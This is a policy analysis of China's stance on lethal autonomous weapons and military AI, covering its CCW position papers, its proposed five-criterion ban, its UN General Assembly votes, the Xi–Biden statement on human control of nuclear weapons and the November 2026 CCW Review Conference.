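# Would China's military be held back from using dangerous AI in war?

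## The question and the terms it needs

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's military, and it answers to the Chinese Communist Party as well as the state. The PLA is buying and developing drones, target-recognition software and command aids that rely on artificial intelligence. Meanwhile, Chinese diplomats ask other governments to keep such weapons under human control.

Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, has taken both positions. On 17 July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that AI must always be under human control, according to China Military's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), a report on the PLA's English-language news site. He was speaking about AI in general, not weapons. On 30 July he told the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, that China should "gradually establish an intelligent military system", according to China Military's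 *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026).

China's arms control white paper of November 2025, available on its Ministry of Foreign Affairs website, states in one short chapter that people must control all relevant weapons systems and that China "advances its military intelligence", meaning the use of AI in its forces, not spying. Officials in Beijing see no conflict between these positions, and the two can fit together, since an army can put AI into nearly all its equipment and still leave the decisions to people. That doesn't settle whether the PLA would do so in a war. Governments drafting a treaty on autonomous weapons have to judge whether a Chinese signature would change what the PLA builds and uses. Officers planning for a crisis have to guess whether a person ordered a Chinese drone to open fire, and whether that person could still stop the next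 attack.

### In, on and out of the loop

States have never agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. The US military has its own, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains. The American terms are useful because they classify weapons by what the human operator does rather than by how sophisticated the machine is.

With a human *in* the loop, a person selects the target and the weapon attacks only that. Some guided missiles work this way, steering themselves after launch towards a target a person chose. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon picks its own targets while a person watches and can stop it. One example is a warship's defensive gun in automatic mode, which fires on incoming missiles faster than a sailor could aim but can be switched off by a sailor. With a human *out* of the loop, people have no role after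 the system is launched.

The Harpy, an Israeli-made munition, belongs in the last group. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes how it works in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). A crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, searches for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar goes silent. People have already judged that hostile radars are lawful targets, compiled the library and set how close a match has to be, but the machine selects which radar to hit.

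So a government could argue that the Harpy is under human control. Diplomats in Geneva have tried to close this loophole with draft wording in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), which still counts a weapon as autonomous when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. An autonomous weapon is therefore one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diplomats call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. "Human control" refers more loosely to a commitment that people will keep authority over the use of force, and states disagree about what it requires. In 2022, China added its own term, the "unacceptable" autonomous weapon, for a narrower class that it would ban and that it defines by five characteristics.

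### Which uses are dangerous

Much military AI, such as software that predicts when a truck will need a new gearbox, raises none of these worries, but four uses do.

One kind of dangerous AI is a weapon that nobody can recall. The Congressional Research Service notes that autonomous weapons appeal to armed forces largely because they could work where an enemy has jammed or cut communications. But without communications, a commander cannot call the weapon back if a ceasefire begins or the target turns out to be a civilian ferry.

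Another is a weapon that keeps learning after launch. American rules require a system to be tested again if machine learning changes its behaviour. A weapon that changes in flight cannot be retested before it attacks.

Decision-support systems are harder to classify. They sort information and propose plans or targets for a commander to approve. The danger is that approval becomes a formality, either because proposals arrive faster than staff can check them or because the software presents a poor inference as a reliable one. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told a US congressional commission that he expected the PLA to use AI for tactical and operational planning, a version of what Chinese military experts have called a "command brain" (Stokes 2024, *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*).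 A treaty covering only autonomous weapons would not restrict these tools, because they inform a human decision rather than select targets themselves.

The last is AI in nuclear command, anywhere between the warning sensors and the launch order, where a single error could be irreversible. Stokes thought that Beijing would hesitate to use AI for strategic decisions in the near and middle term, because the technology was immature and because Chinese leaders insist on tight political control of nuclear weapons. Better technology would remove only the first reason.

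### A Party army in its third stage

The Central Military Commission (CMC), a Party organ chaired by Xi, commands the PLA. *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026) describes it as the army's overall high command. When a Chinese diplomat promises to keep weapons under human control, the promise comes from the Foreign Ministry, but the CMC would have to issue the orders to carry it out.

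*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, names the three stages into which Chinese planners divide the PLA's modernization. Mechanization (*jixiehua*) means modern ships, aircraft and vehicles. Informatization (*xinxihua*) means linking them through networks to improve command and make strikes more precise. Intelligentization (*zhinenghua*) means adding AI and related technologies. The stages overlap, and according to Stokes, Beijing made this deliberate in 2020 by setting the PLA the goal of advancing on all three together by 2027. A companion policy, military-civil fusion, draws companies and universities into military technology, although its actual extent is unclear.

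"Intelligentized warfare" is the PLA's name for war in which AI is used throughout sensing, command and weapons. As of 2024 the PLA had published no official guidance on the concept, and Bresnick judged that the definitions in circulation were deliberately vague. A colonel's article on the subject therefore gives the colonel's own interpretation, which may differ from the PLA's.

### The law of war and the talks in Geneva

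International humanitarian law (IHL) is the law of armed conflict. Under IHL, an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, must not attack where the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain, and must take precautions to reduce that harm. Parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must also check whether a new weapon would be lawful to use, which is called an Article 36 review.

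These duties fall on people, and autonomous weapons make it harder to fulfil the duty to verify the specific object under attack. Sari, writing for the Lieber Institute, points out that someone can know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object a sensor has found is a launcher or an ice-cream van. If the weapon chooses its target after launch, the person who launched it cannot have checked that target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) concludes that the user must be satisfied at activation that every possible strike will be lawful, which in practice means tight limits on area, duration and type of target. Sari thinks this is unworkable and would let the machine do part of the checking, provided that its operator can predict how it will do so. Both the ICRC and Sari claim to apply the same law, so a promise to comply with IHL, which China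 and other states make, leaves open how much a human has to do.

The talks that might settle this take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. They began informally in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has conducted them since 2017. China's *Working paper* (2025) to the convention's members calls the CCW the most appropriate forum for the subject. The CCW decides by consensus, so any one state can block a result. The GGE adopted a final report in September 2026, but in November the treaty's Review Conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, attributes the outcome mainly to those two countries;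 Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". During the year's first GGE session, bdnews24 (2026) noted that states agree international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons but have almost no binding standards specific to them.

### What could hold an army back

Five things might restrain the PLA. One is a treaty, which works only if China joins and the Party then turns the obligation into orders. Domestic law is another, if it applies to the military and someone has the authority to enforce it against commanders. The chain of command can restrain the PLA more directly, because a leadership that wants to make every important decision itself has reason to distrust both a machine that decides on its own and an officer who would switch one on without asking. Public opinion could matter if citizens, engineers or companies objected and the Party cared.

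The fifth is the PLA's own fear that the system will fail, which could hold it back even without a humanitarian motive. Bresnick read 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, 59 of which discussed obstacles to building or fielding it. Many of the authors worried that insufficiently trustworthy systems could strike Chinese troops, kill civilians, start or escalate wars by accident, or simply fight badly. They also thought the PLA's testing and evaluation were too weak.

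All five can produce the same behaviour in peacetime. Suppose the PLA owns a drone swarm that could in principle attack without approval, but in every exercise an operator approves each strike. The commanders may not want the swarm to act alone, they may want it to but have orders against it, or the swarm may confuse trucks with missile launchers so often that nobody could rely on it. An observer with a satellite photograph of the exercise cannot tell which explanation is correct.

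The difference between being unwilling, forbidden and unable to use dangerous AI would begin to matter in a war. A military that is unwilling has judged that the risks outweigh the benefits, and it may judge differently if it is losing. A prohibition lasts only until someone with the authority to lift it does so. American rules, for example, require senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive that review for "urgent military need". Inability stops restraining a military when engineers fix the fault, or when a commander under pressure convinces himself that they have.

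The categories also overlap. An army may be unwilling to use a system because it fears the system is unable to do the job, and this reluctance should fade as the software improves. Whether a limit is a preference or a prohibition can depend on rank. If Xi prefers that no weapon fire without a human decision, a brigade commander must treat that preference as a prohibition, though Xi himself can quickly change it. A finding that "the PLA may not do this" is therefore incomplete until we know who imposed the prohibition and who could lift it.

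### What outsiders can see

The PLA's operational regulations and its rules of engagement, the standing orders on who may fire at what and with whose approval, would answer much of this, but the PLA keeps them secret. The American waiver clause is public, but nobody outside the Chinese system can say whether the PLA has a similar clause, or even a rule for it to waive. This secrecy is not evidence that the PLA permits unsupervised attack, since the secret documents could strictly ban it.

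Outsiders have to rely on the evidence available to them. Diplomatic papers and votes are public and precise about wording, but supporting a rule commits China to little while no treaty contains it. China's conduct under earlier weapons treaties is better evidence of how it treats its obligations, although those treaties cover other weapons. Chinese statutes and Party regulations set out who formally holds authority, and surveys record what citizens tell pollsters.

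Military journals come closest to the PLA's own thinking, but they need careful reading. Bresnick warns that their writers may not know about the newest systems or may lack permission to discuss them, and that openly criticizing the PLA can damage a career. He therefore read recommendations for future work as veiled admissions of present weakness. That reading is sensible, but it is still an inference.

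Parades, exercises, procurement notices and exports give evidence about hardware but reveal much less about autonomy. As Stokes pointed out, an uncrewed aircraft may be anything from a remote-controlled toy to a machine that picks its own targets. The difference lies in software, which satellites can't photograph. A claim about what the PLA would do in a war therefore has to combine this partial evidence with reasoning about how armed forces behave when they lose communications and are short of time.

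## What China says should be banned and what it would allow

Chinese diplomats have set out their position on autonomous weapons in short papers and speeches since 2016, most of them for the CCW talks in Geneva. They have usually favoured some kind of binding treaty, but have changed their view of which weapons it should ban and when states should start negotiating it.

### Ten years of position papers

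China sounded most worried at the beginning. In its *Position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016), China doubted that an autonomous weapon could tell soldiers from civilians, said it could not make proportionate decisions, and expected difficulty in holding anyone accountable for its use. China argued that national legal reviews of new weapons would not solve these problems because they vary from state to state and their findings are not binding. It therefore supported a binding protocol on the use of these weapons, modelled on the CCW's protocol against blinding lasers. It also demanded that states first agree on what a lethal autonomous weapons system is, and it has never dropped that demand.

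In April 2018 China seemed to move in two directions within a few days. In its new position paper, it no longer supported a protocol, as Kania (2018) pointed out in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. In the same paper, China warned against any prejudged outcome that might impede the development of AI, and described lethal autonomous weapons by five features so demanding that few machines would have them all. Then, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a protocol against the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of non-governmental organizations, promptly added China, along with Austria, Colombia and Djibouti, to its list of countries calling for a ban.

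The Chinese delegation told campaigners that the ban would cover using the weapons but not developing or producing them, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018). Under such a rule, a state could design, build and stockpile the weapons, and would violate the rule only by using them in battle.

China's next major paper, from December 2021, addressed military AI as a whole and proposed no ban (China 2021). China asked major countries not to seek "absolute military advantage", and wanted all countries to restrain their own research and avoid using immature technology. It wrote that weapons "must be under human control" and that "efforts must be made" to ensure that people can suspend them at any time.

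Eight months later, China again called for a ban in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), the most detailed statement of its position. China reused the five features from 2018 almost word for word but changed what they defined. In 2018 they defined all lethal autonomous weapons, so a machine that lacked any one of them fell outside the discussion. Now they defined only the "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and China conceded that states should regulate the others. China also stopped limiting the ban to use. It proposed an instrument "to prohibit such weapons systems" but did not specify whether this includes building them.

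Since then, Chinese diplomats have said more about when a treaty should come than about what it should contain. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2024) says a treaty should come "when conditions are ripe". The ministry's *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) says "when the conditions are mature", and adds that there must first be consensus on a working characterisation of the weapons and on the scope of the rules. The working paper that China submitted to the CCW that November contains neither a ban nor the five features.

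Outsiders have not always counted this as support for a treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, an article on the views governments sent to the UN in 2024, lists China among the prominent countries that oppose a treaty or are undecided. That is a little harsh, since wanting a treaty later is not the same as opposing one. But China has never said who decides when conditions are ripe, and in a body that works by consensus, it can always hold up a treaty by saying they aren't.

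In September 2026 the GGE partly met the condition. Its consensus report includes a working characterisation, which the chair said depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended, according to a machine transcript from the United Nations. China welcomed the report the following week and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" for further work, according to the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Its delegate did not say whether conditions were now ripe. Løvold reported that the Review Conference in November produced no negotiating mandate.

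### Five characteristics, all at once

In the 2022 paper, China gives the unacceptable autonomous weapon these basic characteristics:

- Lethality: it carries a sufficient lethal charge and has the means to use it.
- Autonomy: from the start of a task to its end, people neither intervene in what it does nor control it.
- Impossibility of termination: once it has started, nobody can stop it.
- Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
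- Evolution: it learns by interacting with its environment and expands its own functions and capabilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

China introduced its list of five characteristics with the words "include but not limited to", which suggests that other features could also make a weapon unacceptable. In the next paragraph, however, it proposed a ban on weapons with "all of the five characteristics", so a weapon that lacked any one of them would fall outside the ban.

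The words "not limited to" don't obviously widen the ban. If a weapon must have every listed characteristic to be banned, adding a sixth would narrow the ban further. On a more generous reading, China was leaving room for states to add other kinds of unacceptable weapon later. The paper allows for that reading, but China gave no example of such a weapon and proposed no instrument to prohibit one.

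Several of the criteria are also hard to apply on their own. An officer who draws a box on a map and presses "launch" has intervened in the task, unless the task begins only after launch. "Human expectations" could mean those of the designer, the commander or an outside expert. A designer who expects the software to change a great deal will rarely find that it has exceeded expectations. China conceded part of this in the paper by encouraging states to work out more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution. The criterion of indiscriminate killing would mostly repeat existing law, because IHL already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature.

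States disagree even on whether a weapon must be lethal to be covered. At the GGE session of September 2025, China, Russia, the United States, India, Israel and others insisted on keeping the word "lethal" (Varella 2025, *Make It or Break It*). China had argued in 2022 that the CCW does not exist to prohibit all conventional weapons and that the debate would lose its focus without lethality. Brazil, Mexico, Switzerland and other states replied that IHL does not classify weapons by whether they kill, and that an autonomous weapon can also injure people or damage objects.

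China says an acceptable weapon may have "a high degree of autonomy" but must always be under human control. It said this means that people can use the weapon in a secure, credible, reliable and manageable way and suspend it at any time, and that the weapon complies with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution in international humanitarian law. China also wanted states to train the people who build and use such weapons, and to sort the weapons into tiers with different rules for each.

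Countries would choose their own measures and how to implement them, "based on their own national situation". In its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), China likewise asked countries to write domestic rules for military AI in general that fit their national conditions. In 2016, however, it had found national weapons reviews inadequate because they differed between states and bound nobody.

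### Three invented weapons

Suppose an army owns three weapons. The first is a swarm of forty small explosive drones that searches a valley for armoured vehicles and chooses which to hit, while an operator watches and can recall it over a working link. The second is an attack drone flying to an artillery position. Its operator can recall it until the enemy jams the link, after which it flies on, finds a gun and attacks, and nobody can stop it. The third is a machine that roams a town and attacks anyone it detects, soldier or civilian. It has no operator and no off switch, and it keeps retraining itself, so after a week it has begun to ambush rescuers, which its makers did not foresee.

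| China's criterion | Swarm with a recall signal | Drone with a jammed link | Learning machine with no off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the whole task | No | No, the operator had control until the jamming | Yes |
| Impossible to terminate | No | Yes, after the jamming | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | No | No | Yes |
| Evolution beyond expectations | No | No | Yes |
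| Result | Acceptable if it complies with IHL | Outside the ban, but fails the terms for acceptable weapons | Inside the ban |

China's proposed ban would cover only the machine that learns, and its makers could avoid the ban by adding an off switch or freezing the software before launch. The machine would still be illegal under the existing law of war because it attacks civilians.

The drone with the jammed link is the most realistic of the three, and it fits neither of the two categories into which China proposed to divide autonomous weapons. It meets only two of the five criteria, so the ban doesn't cover it. It isn't acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it "at any time". Taken literally, that phrase is much stricter than the ban. It would rule out weapons that keep working when communications fail, which is one of the main things armed forces want from autonomy. China recognised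 the attraction in the same paper, writing that autonomy exists to reduce dependence on people and outside resources and to help weapons survive on the battlefield.

A government that wanted to field the drone could partly justify doing so with China's own wording. The 2021 paper requires only "efforts" to ensure that people can suspend a weapon. The 2022 paper drops that qualifier, but in it China also wrote that countries should consider "confrontation on the modern battlefields" when they regulate acceptable weapons, and jamming is a normal part of such confrontation.

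Other proposals would ban a different set of weapons. Thirteen states, later sixteen, offered the GGE a draft protocol in July 2022, just before China's paper appeared. As they described it in a 2024 United Nations collection of national views, it would prohibit designing, making, possessing or using any autonomous weapon that people cannot use with meaningful human control. It would also set specific limits on the weapons it allows, including their types of target and how long and over how large an area they operate. The ICRC's *Working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026) recommends a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, which would cover the learning machine even if it had an off switch and perfect aim.

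The GGE's own draft of summer 2026 would prohibit using these weapons where nobody can anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as IHL requires. The ICRC (2026) regards this as applying the existing rules against indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Whether the rule allowed the jammed drone would depend on how far it could wander and what else it might mistake for a gun. In all of these proposals, one serious defect is enough to prohibit a weapon, or at least a particular use of it, whereas China would ban only weapons that have five defects at once.

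### Is the ban worth having?

Critics think China would give up nothing under the ban it proposes, because a commander has no use for a weapon that he cannot stop, that kills whoever is nearest, including his own troops, and that changes in ways its makers didn't expect. Kania doubted in 2018 that the PLA would ever unleash fully autonomous "killer robots", because it has a culture of centralized command and hesitates to trust even its own people with autonomy. She thought a ban on such machines could be symbolic and implicitly legitimize everything short of them. The 2011 edition of the PLA's dictionary of military terms defines AI weapons far more broadly, as weapons that automatically pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets. Kania also raised the possibility that China wanted to put pressure on the United States and other democracies, where public opinion on these weapons matters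 more.

Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum reached a similar conclusion eight years later in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). He argued that because a weapon must have all five traits to be banned, the ban leaves out a wide range of systems, many of which China is developing. Some of them could still fail to tell civilians from combatants in a crowded place. He added that if a system is mostly autonomous and a person is only loosely involved, it is harder to establish who should answer for an unlawful attack.

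In the 2022 paper, China defended its approach by arguing that autonomy in some of the steps leading to an attack, from observation to decision to action, may harm nobody. A reconnaissance drone that flies itself is one example. A general prohibition could therefore take away legitimate means of defence, and even peaceful uses of the technology, without protecting civilians. China also argued that widening the discussion would cause more disagreement among states and make any result less likely. It preferred to ban what everyone can agree is intolerable and regulate the rest.

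Other states have made similar arguments. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with heavy drone use, told the GGE in August 2026 that an instrument will be effective only if states are ready to accept it, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Many European states also want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. China's criteria reflect a wider debate too, as delegates at the April 2018 session were already discussing whether a "stop button" and self-learning belonged in a definition, according to a United Nations summary. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia saw no convincing case for any new restrictions, so even a narrow ban goes further than Russia would.

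The defence justifies separating banned weapons from allowed ones, but it does much less to justify where China draws the line. A very narrow ban would be a reasonable start if firm common rules covered all other weapons, but China leaves those rules to each government, including its own. The critics are right that the ban would change almost nothing. The phrase that could restrain the PLA is the one about being able to suspend a weapon at any time, and China has not proposed making it binding on anyone.

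### "Human control", without "meaningful"

China's own documents do not support Mako's further claim that China has held clearly and consistently in the GGE that these weapons must stay under "meaningful human control". In its 2016 paper, China called "meaningful human control" and "human judgement" vague concepts that could not replace a strict definition of the human role. In its 2021 and 2022 papers, its October 2024 statement and its April 2025 submission, it called for "human control" with no adjective. Its October 2025 statement uses only "controllable".

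The word "meaningful" matters because it sets a minimum. If a person approves forty targets a minute based on a coloured dot, a state that has promised "human control" can say that a human was in control, but a state that has promised "meaningful" control would have to show that the person had enough information and time to refuse. China's complaint in 2016 was fair, since states still argue about what "meaningful" requires. But China had asked for something stricter, and its 2022 explanation relies on words like "manageable" and "credible". The only concrete power that explanation gives a person is to suspend the weapon, which describes a person on the loop and would not require the PLA to have anyone approve each attack.

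None of these documents is an order to the PLA. On 13 April 2018, the day the delegation called for a ban on use, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, as Kania noted. The two announcements were compatible because the proposed ban did not cover development. If the PLA fielded a weapon that nobody could suspend, other governments could quote the documents, and Chinese diplomats would have to explain how the weapon fits the position they have held since 2021. Orders from the CMC determine whether a brigade commander must keep a recall channel open and who can excuse him from doing so, but China's papers for Geneva include nothing about those orders.

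## How China has voted and what it has agreed to

China abstained in UN General Assembly votes on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2025. A majority can pass these resolutions over any state's objection, but they aren't binding. Governments can write binding rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any one of them can block a decision. In November 2026, China accepted a CCW decision that postpones the choice between binding and voluntary rules.

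### Resolutions on autonomous weapons

Each autumn the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on draft resolutions, and the full Assembly votes on them some weeks later. The committee has approved a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) | China's vote |
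|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152 for | Abstained in committee |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166 for | Unconfirmed |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | Abstained in both |
| 2026 | 163 for | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The United Nations' meeting summary *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records China's 2023 abstention. For 2025, the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) has the committee's official roll call, and its *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists China among the seven states that abstained in the full Assembly on 1 December. The committee figures for the other two years come from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The full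 Assembly's figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Podar's *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* (2024). China has plausibly abstained every time, but this is not established.

The UN library's entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists China as an additional sponsor of the resolution, although China abstained in the vote. This is almost certainly a cataloguing mistake, and the names probably belong to a different resolution. The same note lists Russia, which voted against the resolution, and Nicaragua, which abstained. It also cites the record of the Assembly's 51st meeting, but the vote took place at the 52nd. Five of the supposed additional sponsors, including Mexico and the Philippines, had already sponsored the draft in committee, according to the list in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution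 on autonomous weapons* (2025), which does not include China.

A vote in favour would have committed China to little. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In 2024 it arranged two days of talks in New York, open to all UN members. Ninety-six states attended in May 2025, and a Chinese delegate spoke on 12 May, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). The 2025 resolution did even less, as the Assembly only encouraged states to hold further exchanges and called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

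The committee also voted on individual paragraphs. In 2025 China abstained on the paragraph about future negotiations, which passed by 135 votes to 5, with 13 abstentions. That abstention is hard to reconcile with China's stated wish for an eventual treaty under the CCW, since the paragraph left the work under the CCW and set no date. Japan, South Korea and India also abstained on the paragraph but, unlike China, voted for the resolution as a whole.

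China also abstained on a paragraph that only put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the following year. An objection to handling autonomous weapons outside the CCW would explain this abstention but not the one on future negotiations, for which reluctance about timing seems the more likely reason.

China explained its 2025 vote to the committee, but Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists the speakers without summarising what they said. The closest statement of China's reasons is its speech to the same committee that October, in which its Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked for agreement on definitions before any negotiation. Other states raised similar points in 2023. Iran, which abstained, complained that the draft did not define the weapons. Russia, which voted against, said the Assembly was undermining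 the GGE. Russia also opposed any binding instrument, whereas China says it wants one eventually.

China abstained in both 2023 and 2025, while the United States and India changed their votes. The United States supported the 2023 resolution and opposed the 2025 one, and India did the reverse. Russia voted against both. Because the United States voted in favour in 2023, China did not have American opposition as political cover when it abstained that year.

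### Military AI and nuclear command

China has been more willing to support resolutions that do not single out autonomous weapons. In November 2025 it voted for a resolution on military AI in general, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, which the First Committee approved by 163 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. China also supported all fourteen paragraphs that the committee voted on separately, while the United States supported only one of them and opposed the resolution as a whole.

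In that resolution, the Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges in Geneva about the opportunities and risks of military AI and about possible rules. China's support shows that it is willing to have the subject discussed in a UN forum outside the CCW, which weakens the idea that it abstains on autonomous weapons only because of the forum. But its support does not show that it would accept limits, because the resolution contains no binding limits.

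In a second new resolution, the Assembly demanded that people keep "control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The committee approved it by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, and the full Assembly then adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain, France, Russia and the United States voted against it, and only China did not. The United Nations summary does not show whether China voted in favour, abstained or was absent.

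### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea also started a series of summits on the responsible military use of AI, where countries can endorse voluntary declarations. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, China endorsed the closing "Call to Action" along with the United States and several dozen other countries. It committed governments to responsible use in general terms but set no rules for particular weapons.

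In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action". China sent a delegation but did not endorse it. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration. Neither China nor the United States signed.

None of these documents was binding, so China was not avoiding a legal obligation when it did not endorse the Blueprint in Seoul. The Blueprint's greater detail may have been a reason. One passage called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons, which would cover the information leaders use to decide on a launch as well as the launch order itself. Two months later, Xi accepted a much narrower sentence on the same subject.

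### What Xi agreed with two American presidents

Xi met Joe Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Chinese government's account included both points.

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That month, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to match a commitment that Britain, France and the United States had already made to leave decisions about using nuclear weapons to people. Xi later made that commitment in Lima.

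The statement has one advantage over anything Chinese diplomats have submitted in Geneva, which is that Xi made the commitment himself and, as chair of the CMC, could turn it into an order to the PLA. He probably gave up little by making it, though, because a leadership that already insists on tight political control of its nuclear weapons has its own reasons for keeping the launch decision in human hands.

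The sentence is also narrow, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could still interpret radar and satellite data, judge whether an attack was under way, and rank the possible responses, and both governments could truthfully say that a person had made the decision. The demand that the General Assembly adopted a year later covers much more of this process, which may be one reason the United States voted against it after agreeing with Xi in Lima.

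Xi and Biden announced no means of verification. An inspector would need to see each military's software and standing orders, which neither government would show the other. The sentence also doesn't cover conventional weapons. Only the leaders' remark about prudence and responsibility applies to drones, missiles and swarms, and it is vague enough that a general could field an autonomous weapon and still claim to have been prudent.

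In May 2026 Xi and Donald Trump agreed to open a dialogue on AI. The agreement does not require either military to change anything. It is unconfirmed whether military AI is on the agenda. If it is, it would matter whether Beijing sends officers from the CMC or only Foreign Ministry officials, who cannot commit the PLA.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties hold a review conference every five years. The seventh, in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, was their chance to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty based on the GGE's work. In September 2025, forty-two states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft.

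Løvold, who reported on the conference, describes how the proposal was weakened during the week. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the plan was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Some delegations wanted to "consider and formulate" rather than "negotiate", and to produce an "instrument or instruments" rather than a protocol. Another disputed passage suggested that the result would mainly clarify existing law.

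On Friday a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone in the room seemed to understand. The majority then made a series of concessions to win over Russia and the United States. The framework protocol became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements and no such presumption. The draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" at about two on Saturday morning, but they were gone by half past three, after Russia reportedly objected to them.

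States were left with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The talks will run for two more years, and according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA, the agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding. Delegates said informally that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing him to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got the process they wanted, in which either can veto a move to binding rules.

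China has the same veto and did not use it on the final text. Løvold attributes none of the changes to China and does not say whether China was in the majority that wanted a binding protocol. In September, China had asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate", and the parties reached one by removing everything that any of them would not accept.

China's absence from this account is weak evidence that it was being helpful. The final bargaining was private, and if China shared some of Russia's objections, it had no need to raise them while Russia was doing so. It is equally possible that China would have accepted the word "negotiate" and saw no point in arguing with Russia about it at 3 a.m.

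### Blocking, hedging or waiting

Chinese officials tend to present the United States as the obstacle to arms control, and they usually mean the United States when they complain about countries seeking "absolute military advantage". In October 2026 China again called at the UN for stronger multilateral arms control, according to *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily.

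Recent events give this view some support. In 2025 the United States voted against all three Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons, military AI and nuclear command, while China voted against none. At the Review Conference the United States helped weaken a mandate that most states wanted. A Chinese official could reasonably object to committing China to limits that its main rival refuses to negotiate.

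American opposition can explain why China would hesitate now, but not why it hesitated earlier. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution and endorsed the Seoul Blueprint, and China did neither.

There is little evidence that China is blocking a treaty outright. It has cast no known vote against these resolutions, it spoke at the New York talks, and it let both the GGE's report of September 2026 and the November decision pass. A government determined to prevent any rules could have vetoed either one, though it would have had no reason to if it expected the result to be harmless.

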